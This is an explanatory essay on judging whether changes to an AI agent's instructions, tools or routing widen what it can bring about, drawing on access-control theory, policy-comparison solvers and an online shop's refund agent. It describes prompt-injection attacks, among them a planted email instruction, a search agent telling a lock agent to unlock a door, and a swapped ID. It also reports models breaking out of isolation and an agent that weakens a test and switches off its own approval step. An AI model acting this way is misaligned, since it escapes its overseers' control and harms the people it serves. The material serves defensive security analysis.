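# Deciding Whether a Change to an AI Agent's Instructions Expands Its Authority

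## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and what it can bring about

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. Besides explaining a shop's refund policy, as a chatbot can, an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer support requests. They direct these agents largely in ordinary prose, such as standing instructions, a description of each tool and a sentence about when to pass a case on.

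A manager who wants quicker refunds can change an AI agent's behavior by rewording one line of its instructions. Many such edits affect only tone, but some lead the agent to move money or send out data in ways it would not have before, even though nobody has changed a password, spending cap or access list. Computer security usually focuses on who may access what, which these edits do not change. Access-control researchers met a version of this problem in the 1970s. They distinguished what a program may do from what it can bring about, and that distinction also applies to agents, with one adjustment.

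### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs a program around it, which engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness builds the text that the model receives, processes the reply, runs any tool call the reply contains and feeds back the result. It repeats this loop without needing a person to guide each step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness broadly, as all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model.

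The harness around a model can greatly affect its performance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a coding benchmark of 50 tasks on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The paper gives a provisional list of eight functions that make up the harness. A few parts of the harness matter most for questions of authority.

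The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Tools are functions that the harness runs at the model's request, such as a database lookup or a payment. Each tool has a name, a prose description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and the values each may take. Credentials are the keys and passwords that a tool presents to an outside service. The service checks the credential but has no access to the reasoning behind the model's request.

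Permission settings determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness refuses. A sandbox restricts which files, networks and processes the code run by the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because either can fail while the other works. A properly isolated agent can still destroy files in its own workspace, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

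Larger systems also need routing, the rules that decide which agent or model handles a request. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a triage agent that receives a customer's message and passes the conversation to an order agent, which has the tool for starting a refund. In OpenAI's software, the model chooses the route. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, each route appears to the model as a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and the developer can add a plain-language description of when to use it. A developer can therefore change the routing by adding a destination that the agent could not reach before or by rewording the description of one it could already reach.

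The system prompt, tool descriptions and handoff descriptions are plain language, while credentials, spending caps and sandbox limits are settings or code. The plain-language part can grow. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) moved much of what a harness does from code into an editable document, including the stages of a task, the roles of helper agents, and when to retry or stop. For one coding harness, about 60,100 tokens of code material (a token is a word or part of one) became a document of 2,900 tokens. An agent run from the document resolved 73% of the test problems, compared with 67% for the original code. Pan and colleagues left sandboxing, parsing and tests in code because those have to behave the same way every time.

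Some of an agent's instructions come from people who may not think of themselves as editing an agent. OpenAI advises developers to write instructions from existing support scripts and policy documents, and supplies a prompt for having a model convert them. It also suggests using a single base prompt with variables. A firm that follows this advice changes its agent's instructions whenever somebody rewrites a help-centre article and reruns the conversion, or changes a value in the table that supplies the variables.

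An agent's instructions don't enforce anything. Gertler and colleagues describe persistent instructions as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule", and add that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. OpenAI's *Building agents* similarly defines instructions, for beginners, as what the system should do and tools as what it can do. What other people can get done through an agent depends on both its instructions and its tools, so this division is a poor guide to consequences, though it is a reasonable way to start building.

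### A refund agent

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop using three tools. `read_order` returns the details of an order. `issue_refund` sends money back, and the payment service rejects any refund above $500. `send_email` delivers a message to any address. In the system prompt, the shop's staff have told the agent to issue refunds of up to $100, ask a supervisor about larger ones, and email only the customer named on the order.

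The payment service's software enforces the $500 limit, so it holds even if a customer talks the model into something foolish. The $100 limit is only written in the agent's instructions, so a customer could persuade the model to exceed it.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain the distinction between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file `/etc/passwd`. Only Alice has permission to read the file, but Alice may send messages to Bob and uses them to send copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission to.

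Permission, in this usage, covers the actions a program may perform on things it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it may cause, either through its own permissions or through permitted dealings with other programs. Suppose a program called Alice may read a file and may talk to another program, Bob, which may not read the file directly. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to obtain the file's contents. That authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions, so Bob loses it if Alice stops sending copies, even though the list of permissions stays the same.

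*Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, gives a version more like the shop example, in which Alice writes whatever text Bob asks for into the file. The customer is in Bob's position, and the refund agent is in Alice's. The customer has no permission to use the payment service, but a customer who asks for $80 back on a damaged lamp gets it because the agent is allowed to call the service and its instructions lead it to do so.

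The computer scientist Alan Karp gave another everyday example in Nicol's 2026 mailing-list thread *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server may read the file that holds a home page, so an analysis of permissions alone would suggest that secrets would be safe in the file. But anyone who requests the page sees them, because the server reads the file and shows its contents. Karp also made a point that matters for edits, which is that if something you call on starts behaving differently, your authority changes even though your permission doesn't.

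The idea predates these names. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguished two ways of getting information. In a *de jure* transfer, a user acquires the right to the information. For example, Abel takes over Baker's right to read a file, then reads it. In a *de facto* transfer, the user acquires only the contents. For example, Baker asks Charlie to copy a file into a mailbox they can both use, then reads the copy there. Baker never holds the right to read Charlie's file, and depends on Charlie to copy it accurately and update the copy when the original changes.

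The distinction unsettles a familiar rule of security design, least privilege, under which a program should have no more access than its job requires. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the rule means least permission or least authority, and think the gap between the readings enormous. They illustrate excess authority with two Unix commands that copy one file to another. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` hands the program `cp` two names. To open whatever files a user might name, `cp` must be able to reach everything that the user can reach. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` the user's own command interpreter opens the two files first and hands them over already open, so `cat` needs access to those two and nothing else. (On ordinary systems it runs with all the user's authority anyway.)

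The shop's `send_email` is designed like `cp`. The model writes the address as text, the tool can send to any address, and one line of the prompt specifies the right recipient.

### Two bounds on authority

What Bob will eventually be able to do depends on every program between him and the file, and in general nobody can work that out exactly. Miller and Shapiro instead use a bound, which is a set that contains everything Bob could bring about and possibly more. Bob can't cause any effect outside the set, but he may or may not be able to cause one inside it.

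Their first bound depends only on how permissions are arranged. Bishop and Snyder show how to calculate such a bound. They draw users and files as points in a graph, draw the rights between them as arrows, and look for a path of reads and writes along which information could travel. The path can't include two passive files in a row, since neither could move anything to the other. For *de facto* transfers alone, the search time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. This speed requires the pessimistic assumption that everyone along the path cooperates fully. Miller and Shapiro describe the approach as treating all programs as hostile.

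The second bound, which they call partially behavioural, also takes into account how some of the programs behave. Suppose Alice's code passes on only the first line of the file. An analyst who has read and trusts that code can conclude that Bob's authority covers only the first line. The arrangement-only bound would still include the whole file.

Miller's thesis sets the quantities in order. Write *E* for the authority that Bob will in fact have, *B* for the partially behavioural bound and *T* for the arrangement-only bound. Then *E* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *T*: each set lies inside the next. Miller rates *T* easy to compute and safe, but so large that an analyst who relies on it will reject many acceptable designs. *B* is safe too, takes more work and lets more good designs through. Checking only current permissions is trivial and unsafe, because the check misses every indirect route. For a customer of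 the shop, the quantities come out like this, on the assumption that the agent keeps to its prompt:

| Quantity | What goes into it | Refund the customer can obtain | Can a prompt edit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permission | Who may call what now | None directly | No |
| *T*, arrangement-only bound | Permissions, and the rules for changing them | Up to $500 | No |
| *B*, partially behavioural bound | The same, plus the behaviour of trusted programs | Up to $100, or $500 if a supervisor agrees | Yes |
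| *E*, eventual authority | Everything | Not computable in general | Yes |

The last column follows from the inputs to each calculation. An edit expands authority if it makes at least one action or outcome allowed or reachable that was not before, whatever else it removes. For permissions written as formal rules, a program can often check this by testing whether the new set fits inside the old one. Let *P* be the arrangement of tools, credentials, connections and limits, with the rules for changing them, and let *b* be the agent's behaviour. The first bound, *T*(*P*), depends only on *P*, while the second, *B*(*P*, *b*), depends on both. A prompt edit, meaning a change only to text that the model reads, replaces *b* with some new behaviour *b′* and leaves *P* as it was. The first bound is therefore unchanged. The second becomes *B*(*P*, *b′*), which may contain effects that *B*(*P*, *b*)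 lacked but still lies inside *T*(*P*).

Suppose the staff delete the refund agent's entire prompt. By the first bound, nothing has changed, because a customer might have obtained $500 even with the prompt in place. By the second, the most a customer can get without a supervisor may have risen from $100 to $500.

The argument holds even for an agent that can change its own settings. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. If the agent could do all this from the start, *T* already contained the end state, because the rules for changing permissions are part of *P*. The argument fails, though, when one file contains both prose instructions and settings. If the harness reads its list of permitted tools from that file, someone who edits it may be editing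 *P*.

The arrangement-only bound helps a reviewer decide whether to deploy an agent at all, because it shows the worst that the arrangement allows. It doesn't help the reviewer decide whether a prompt edit expands authority, because under this bound no edit does, not even the deletion just described.

The second bound changes when the instructions are edited, but it is much less safe with a language model. Miller's *B* is safe because the analyst knows how the trusted programs behave. An instruction in a prompt gives much weaker grounds because, as Gertler and colleagues observe, it can influence the model without guaranteeing compliance. If even one customer persuades the agent to give them $150 without a supervisor, then $100 was never a bound in Miller's sense, and a strict analyst would fall back to $500.

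But that would discard useful information. Gertler and colleagues report a result from OpenAI, whose models had broken out of isolation during internal security evaluations in July 2026. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt. This is a single evaluation, and it changed the harness and prompt together, so it does not isolate the effect of the wording. It is still good evidence that an agent's surroundings, including text, change its behavior by amounts that reviewers should not ignore.

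### "Effective authority" as a working term

A reviewer of edits therefore needs a term for what the agent will bring about in practice. As a working definition, effective authority is the agent's authority after taking into account how the agent behaves under its instructions and how whatever it can reach behaves. Unlike *T* and *B*, effective authority has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong.

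In Miller and Shapiro's account, Bob's authority depends on the programs between him and the file, not on his own habits. On a strict reading, the refund agent has authority to refund $500 whatever its prompt contains, and a prompt edit changes only the authority of the customers and others who deal with the agent. Effective authority adjusts this account by also counting the agent's own conduct. Two shops are in different positions if only one has an agent that would pay out $300 on its own, even if both agents hold identical credentials.

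The term "effective authority" has no settled meaning. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses it for the authority that current evidence justifies, up to a ceiling the agent's principal has declared. In that sense, a trading agent that hasn't changed can lose effective authority because the market turns chaotic and the old test results no longer apply. Its effective authority can also never exceed the ceiling. Under the working definition, effective authority can exceed what anyone intended, which is the reason for measuring it.

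The meaning of "authority" on its own also varies. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measure it by the outcomes that groups of people and agents can bring about together. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use it to mean a subject's ability to access a resource, which leaves out the contrast between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro drew in *Paradigm Regained*. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), including Miller, later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, based on a small programming calculus. A decade later, Miller was still complaining in the *Permity* thread that "even among ourselves we misstate it".

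Instructed scope is what the text given to an agent permits, or what a reader takes it to permit. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, where access rules set exact limits, with agents that receive their authority in ambiguous natural language, and examines whether agents stay within the scope they were given when nothing forces them to. An agent's conduct can differ from its instructed scope. If the refund agent has been granting $150 refunds against its instructions, raising the written limit to $150 widens its scope but may not change what it does.

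### Five edits

The shop's staff consider five changes to the refund agent. Each applies separately to the original set-up, and none gives the agent a new credential or raises the payment service's $500 cap.

- (A) In the prompt, $100 becomes $300.
- (B) "Ask a supervisor" becomes "resolve requests promptly".
- (C) Billing disputes go to an accounts agent that can change the ledger, the shop's record of what customers have paid and owe.
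- (D) `send_email` gains an optional argument: the path of a file to attach.
- (E) "The customer named on the order" becomes "the customer".

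## Comparing permissions written as formal rules

Edit A changes $100 to $300 in a sentence that only the model reads. Suppose the staff had instead written the limit as a formal rule, and the harness checked every refund against that rule before passing it to the payment service. A program could then determine exactly whether the edit expands the agent's permissions, usually in under a second.

### The inclusion test

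Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A call is a tool's name plus a value for every argument, so an $80 refund and an $81 refund are different calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines an edit from *P* to *P′* as a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused, and as an expansion otherwise.

Suppose the staff raise the refund limit from $100 to $300 and, in the same edit, remove `send_email`. The agent can no longer send email, but it can now issue refunds between $100 and $300. Neither the old nor the new set of permitted calls contains the other, but the edit is an expansion because it allows calls the old policy didn't. It should count as one, because whoever approved the old policy never agreed to a $200 refund, and removing email doesn't make that refund any safer. If an expansion had to keep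 every old permission as well as add new ones, anyone could avoid the label by removing one permission while adding another.

A replacement rule can expand an agent's authority even if it adds a condition. For example, the staff might replace "refunds up to $100" with "refunds up to $300 on orders less than 30 days old". The new rule no longer allows a $50 refund on an older order, but it is an expansion because it allows a $200 refund on an order from last week, which the old rule did not.

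### Finding a newly allowed call

A program can't compare two policies by listing the calls each one permits, because a free-text argument can have unlimited values. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe customers of Amazon's cloud computing service, AWS, who tried this approach and found it intractable. Other customers searched their policies for suspicious patterns such as wildcards, which is easier but unreliable because what one statement permits can depend on the others.

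The alternative is to translate each policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the calls the policy allows. The program then combines the two formulas into one:

new policy allows *c*, and old policy does not allow *c*

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for a call *c* that makes this true. It handles logical connectives together with facts about numbers, text and other kinds of data. If it finds such a call, the edit is an expansion and the call is a witness to it. If it proves that no such call exists, the edit is a narrowing.

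If we set aside refunds that a supervisor approves, edit A changes the condition for a refund from amount ≤ 100 to amount ≤ 300. The combined condition is amount ≤ 300 and not (amount ≤ 100), which simplifies to 100 < amount ≤ 300. A $200 refund satisfies it, so $200 is a witness. For the opposite edit, from $300 down to $100, the solver would need an amount that is both at most 100 and above 300. No such amount exists, so that edit is a narrowing.

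A witness gives the approver a concrete example to judge, which a changed line in a policy file often doesn't. But the solver won't necessarily return the worst example. It might return $101, which looks harmless, when the same edit also allows $300. To check for larger amounts, a reviewer can add a condition, such as an amount of at least $250, and run the query again.

Backes and colleagues built a tool called Zelkova that makes this comparison for AWS access policies. They illustrate it with two policies for a university course. Policy *X* lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Write *X*₀ and *X*₁ for the two permissions in *X*, *Y*₀ for the permission in *Y* and *Y*₁ for its prohibition. To find out whether *X* is at most as permissive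 as *Y*, Zelkova tests whether this holds for every request:

(*X*₀ or *X*₁) implies (*Y*₀ and not *Y*₁)

It does, so replacing *Y* with *X* would be a narrowing. Replacing *X* with *Y* would be an expansion, even though *Y*'s explicit prohibition makes it look careful, because *Y* opens the folder to the public. A stranger could then read the exam, and a student could read the class roster.

Exact answers are possible because the policy language has no loops and compares numbers without doing arithmetic on them. But wildcards in text make comparing policies PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The policies people write are much easier to compare than the worst case. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds, and that AWS services call it many millions of times a day.

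Testing a few requests by hand is a weak substitute for comparing the rules. In writing about its policy language Cedar, AWS says that most development teams test particular cases, such as whether Alice can view a document, and that this catches only the obvious problems. A tester who tried refunds of $50 and $400 before and after edit A would get the same answers both times.

The same inclusion test works on a tool's schema, which also defines a set of acceptable calls. It does not work directly on the shop's prompt, because someone would first have to translate the sentence about $100 into a formal rule, and could make a mistake.

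### Prohibitions and defaults

Most rule languages have both permissions and prohibitions. In Zelkova's encoding, a policy allows a request if at least one permission covers it and no prohibition does. Deleting a line can therefore narrow the policy or expand it, depending on the kind of line. Suppose `issue_refund` can pay to a card or a gift card, and the shop's rules are these:

- allow `read_order`
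- allow `issue_refund` when the amount is at most $100
- allow `send_email` when the recipient is the address on the order
- forbid `issue_refund` when the method is a gift card

| Edit to the rules | A call it newly allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule allowing `read_order` | None | Narrowing |
| Delete the rule forbidding gift cards | $80 to a gift card | Expansion |
| Limit the refund permission to orders under 30 days old | None | Narrowing |
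| Limit the gift-card prohibition to amounts over $50 | $40 to a gift card | Expansion |
| Add a rule allowing every call | An email to a stranger | Expansion |

The third and fourth edits both add a condition to a rule. The third edit's condition reduces the calls a permission allows, but the fourth's reduces the calls a prohibition blocks. A reviewer who has learned that more conditions mean more safety will mistake the fourth edit for a tightening.

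The last edit reverses the policy's default. In *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025) compare policies written in the Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for stating how people may use digital content. They treat each rule as a database query that picks out the events it covers, then check whether one query's results always lie inside another's. Under their semantics, a policy refuses whatever it doesn't permit, but they point out that adding one permission that matches every event makes the policy permit whatever it doesn't forbid. In the shop's policy, that permission would leave the ban on gift cards as the only rule with any effect. The agent could attempt a refund of any size to a payment card, and only the payment service's $500 cap would limit the amount.

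Another way to compare policies finds every newly allowed call instead of one example. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) rewrites a policy's permissions and prohibitions as permissions alone, then splits these into non-overlapping pieces at every value that appears in either policy. For edit A, the splits at $100 and $300 give four pieces: below $100, exactly $100, between $100 and $300, and exactly $300. The old policy contains the first two pieces and the new one contains all four, so the edit newly allows every refund above $100, up to and including $300.

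Without the cuts, a rule-by-rule comparison can miss an inclusion. In their example, a rule covers ages 21 to 45, and a policy covers 18 to 33 in one piece and 33 to 65 in another. The whole policy covers the rule, but no single piece does. The drawback of the cuts is that the rewritten policy grows exponentially with the number of attributes, such as amount, method and age of order, though only linearly with the number of distinct values. For a short policy that a person has to approve, the complete list seems worth the extra length.

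### Progent: approving only the expansions

Shi and colleagues built Progent to apply the inclusion test while an agent is running. Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, and match text against a pattern. Each rule also specifies whether a refusal ends the run, leaves the decision to the user, or sends the agent an error message and lets it carry on. Progent checks each call without using a language model, applying prohibitions before permissions and refusing any call that no rule matches.

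A language model writes the rules, however. It drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools. The solver classifies this as an expansion, so the update waits for approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes restricting messages to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.

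One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the instruction fools the model into proposing a rule that allows `send_email`, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it. Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement. Between approvals, each policy's set of allowed calls lies inside the one before:

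*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

The guarantee depends on the approver's judgement but not on the model's, because the model only makes proposals. Progent compares each proposal with the policy in force at the time, so an agent that has given up a permission needs approval to get it back. For the same reason, a series of small approved expansions can add up to a policy that nobody would have approved in one step.

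Approval is only practical if requests are rare. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read, 6% of policy updates were expansions. That is encouraging, but a model wrote these updates to fit a policy to a single task. People often edit an agent's standing configuration because the agent has been refusing something they want, so expansions are probably more common among their edits.

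Progent also made attacks succeed less often. When gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, served as the agent and also wrote the policies, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

These figures are weak evidence about the value of requiring approval for expansions, because Shi and colleagues had set Progent to accept every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The protection came from the rules the model wrote. In a separate run on AgentDojo with updates switched off, the initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, slightly better than accepting every expansion. A security-conscious person who reviewed the first policy and every expansion reduced it to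 zero. Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from starting with a narrow policy. The inclusion test adds a guarantee that the policy won't widen unnoticed, which matters more as attackers learn to target the model that writes the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, again with every expansion accepted, and found only a marginal rise in attack success.

Progent's threat model assumes that attackers cannot change the system prompt, and it excludes attacks that use only allowed calls. This is a large gap for the shop. If a customer talks the agent into refunding $90 for an undamaged lamp, the agent makes a call that was already in *A*(*P*). Edit B, which replaces "ask a supervisor" with "resolve requests promptly", also leaves *A*(*P*) unchanged if the rules stay the same.

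### What Amazon's check compares

AWS sells its customers an inclusion test called CheckNoNewAccess. It compares a new policy with an existing one and returns PASS if the new policy grants no new access and FAIL if it does. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the existing policy lets people start and stop virtual machines labelled with their own user name. The new policy lists the same two actions but omits the label condition. The check returns FAIL because anyone under the new policy might be able to stop a colleague's machine. When a customer edits a policy in the web console, the check also highlights the statement that caused the failure, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

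A customer can also compare each new policy with a fixed reference policy instead of the existing one. The reference policy then acts as a ceiling. In AWS's example, it prevents developers from handing certain sensitive roles to a cloud service. Because every edit is checked against the same ceiling, small expansions can't add up to exceed it, as they can when each version is compared only with the previous one. But this check misses expansions that stay within the ceiling. If the shop set a ceiling of $300, edit A would pass. Running both comparisons would catch edit A as well as a series of small edits that eventually exceeds the ceiling.

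AWS's *check_no_new_access* compares two policy documents of the same type, either identity policies, which are attached to users or roles, or resource policies, which are attached to the things people want to reach. But AWS often consults several policies before it allows a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace, in one company account, trying to read a file from a storage bucket called Photo in another. AWS allows this only if a policy in Ace's account permits it and the bucket's policy grants access to Ace or to Ace's account.

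A check on one document can therefore report new access where there is none. If Ace's policy gains permission to read the bucket while the bucket stays closed to Ace's account, the policy grants more than before, but Ace still can't read the bucket.

The opposite error, missing a real expansion, is more serious. In AWS, an explicit prohibition in any relevant policy overrides permissions in the others. Suppose a bucket's policy lets a role in the same account read it, while the role's own policy forbids this and has no other rule about the bucket. If someone deletes the prohibition, the role can read the bucket. But the role's policy alone allows no access to the bucket before or after the edit, so comparing only the two versions of that policy reveals no newly allowed request.

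Progent has the same feature when an organisation layers fixed rules over the rules for each task. A fixed prohibition blocks a call even if the task rules allow it, but if no fixed rule covers the call, the task rules apply. Removing a prohibition so that no fixed rule covers the call doesn't change what the fixed rules allow, but it can change what the agent may do. In both systems, the comparison has to cover the combined policies before and after the edit.

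Barnett and colleagues show that no combination of separate Zelkova results using "and" and "or" reproduces AWS's decisions, because the bucket's policy may name only Ace's account, in which case analyzing that policy alone finds no permission for Ace. Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, models how the AWS authorization engine combines policies and uses Zelkova to analyze each one. This makes it possible to compare whole arrangements of policies, if someone supplies every policy that applies.

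### When permissions run out

So far, *A*(*P*) has been a set of single calls. But some permissions can be used only a limited number of times, so the order and number of calls also matter. Suppose a rule lets the refund agent issue one refund of up to $100 per order, and an edit changes "one" to "two". The old rule also allowed each individual refund that the new rule allows, but a customer can now get $200 back on one order. To detect this, the comparison must cover sequences of calls.

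Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study edits to permissions of this kind. Their opening example shows that checking single calls can give the wrong answer. An agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The permission to delete B is listed before the permission to delete A, and each call uses up the first permission that fits. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, that call uses up the extended permission, and the remaining permission lets it delete A again but not B.

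The agent can delete either A or B as its first call both before and after the edit, so a test of single calls shows no change. But the edit does change which sequences are allowed. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, which it may have needed to do for its job, and it can now delete A and then A again, which the original limits ruled out.

Shivakumar and colleagues separate the question of whether an edit lets in a forbidden sequence from the question of whether every sequence that worked before still works. The second question reverses the inclusion test by checking whether the new set contains the old one. Passing this second test is no evidence of safety. In their report-delivery application, an agent may send a report once. Raising the limit to two preserves every earlier workflow but also permits a second send if a reviewer approves it.

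To certify that an edit preserves earlier workflows, Agenra tries to match every use of an old permission with a use of a new one, while keeping the counts of remaining uses consistent. A proof checker then verifies the match. The researchers wrote 51 revisions of a small policy, including all 24 orderings of its four permissions. Agenra certified all 21 revisions that preserved earlier workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers chose the revisions themselves and say the set isn't a representative sample of maintenance changes.

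They also systematically altered policies to produce 67 faulty versions, then searched each one for forbidden sequences and lost work. Five versions only allowed something forbidden, 22 only lost useful work, and two did both. Seven were not valid policies, and the search gave the same verdicts as before for the remaining 31. Users tend to complain about lost work, but the five versions that only allowed too much would have broken nothing, so a team that relied on complaints would probably have missed them.

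### What has to stay fixed

An inclusion result compares two versions of one policy and takes everything around them as given. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, write out what "given" has to cover. They separate a root policy *K*, which sets limits that nobody can override in day-to-day operation, from an operational policy *P*, which staff revise. An action goes ahead only if both policies permit it and the evidence that each demands is valid. Let Allow(*K*, *P*) be the set of actions that pass, for a particular user intent, body of evidence, context and time. Wu and colleagues define the relation Compat between an old and a new operational policy to hold only when a validation procedure has established that

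Allow(*K*, *P*new) ⊆ Allow(*K*, *P*old)

for every intent, body of evidence, context and time. Edits that only add requirements satisfy the inclusion without any search. If an action must meet all the rules in *P*, one more rule can remove actions but can't admit any. This argument doesn't extend to replacing, deleting, reprioritising or reinterpreting rules, and those edits need an actual comparison. A later version number or a longer list of rules proves nothing.

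Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, an authorization that the system issued under the old policy lapses when the version changes, even if the new policy is proven to be narrower, because the new policy may no longer permit the authorized action.

The relation holds only for a fixed *K*. Suppose the shop's ban on gift-card refunds belongs to the root policy and its $100 refund limit belongs to the operational policy. In one release, the staff lower the limit to $90 and drop the ban. Comparing only the operational policies would show a narrowing, even though the agent can now refund $80 to a gift card.

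The meaning of the rules also has to stay fixed. If "amount" in the refund rule changes from meaning the order total to meaning the price of each item, the rule still reads "at most $100" and the solver finds no difference between the two versions. But a customer who returns five lamps at $90 each can now get $450 back.

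## Authority gained through routing, delegation and other programs

The shop could leave every rule governing the refund agent unchanged and still change what customers can get from it, because the agent deals with programs and people that have their own rights. An agent can ask a more privileged program to act, pass work to another agent, or write something that a program with higher rights will later run. It can also combine calls that are harmless individually. Comparing the agent's old and new permission lists won't reveal any of this if the lists are the same.

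### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a user of Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, wiped out its billing records with a compiler, a program that translates source code. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in the system directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file there, including the billing file. The user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler held the licence.

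Hardy looks for faulty code and finds none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The staff had changed the compiler's permissions for a sensible reason, but the change gave new authority to everyone who could run the compiler.

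Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and couldn't specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for the billing file couldn't pass one on.

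The refund agent is also a deputy, because it acts on customers' requests with the shop's credentials. A deputy can receive requests from other agents as well. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, set up a household system with an agent that controls the smart locks, then added a third-party web-search agent. The search agent had no tool for opening doors, but its hidden system prompt instructed it to ask the lock agent, before each search, to unlock the front door. It broadcast that request to all the agents, and the lock agent complied. The attack can also start with a benign search agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page, and neither version involves editing the lock agent.

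In another of their attacks, even the planned sequence of tool calls stays the same. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads outside data, correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But text planted in the message replaces the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the agent gives the attacker access.

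Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's request. Actions include messages to other agents and tool calls with all their arguments. For example, if a user asks for a web search and the agent messages a lock agent to open a door, both the message and the opening of the door count as escalations because the search requires neither.

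Applying this definition requires knowing *T*q, which Ji and colleagues concede is often unknown in advance. It also classifies what an agent did in a particular run, rather than whether an edit expanded its authority. An agent that looks up one order too many has escalated, even if nobody has changed its configuration. Conversely, edit A lets the agent issue a $200 refund on its own, but the agent hasn't escalated when it pays that refund to a customer who is owed $200.

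### Edit C as a search through a graph

Edit C sends billing disputes to an accounts agent that can change the ledger. Suppose that only the bookkeepers could use the accounts agent before, and that every Friday a payout program transfers any credit balance in the ledger to the customer's bank account. To find out what the edit adds, draw a graph like Bishop and Snyder's, but with an arrow from one person, program or store of data to another if the first can make the second act, or can change what it contains or reads. Before the edit, the arrows are:

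- customer → refund agent
- refund agent → payment service, email, supervisor
- bookkeeper → accounts agent → ledger → payout program

A search that starts from the customer and follows the arrows reaches only the refund agent, the payment service, email and the supervisor. After the edit adds an arrow from the refund agent to the accounts agent, a second search also reaches the accounts agent, the ledger and the payout program.

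Write Reach(*x*) for everything that a search from *x* finds before the edit, including *x* itself. Since the customer can already reach the refund agent, the new arrow changes the customer's reach to

Reach(customer) ∪ Reach(accounts agent)

The edit therefore adds access to anything the accounts agent could already reach but the customer couldn't. A reviewer can identify this added access by examining the accounts agent, without tracing every conversation that might lead there.

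Through the new path, a customer might persuade the shop's two agents to record an $800 credit, which the payout program would transfer on Friday. The payment service would still reject any refund above $500, neither agent would have a new credential, and the payout program would run as it does every week.

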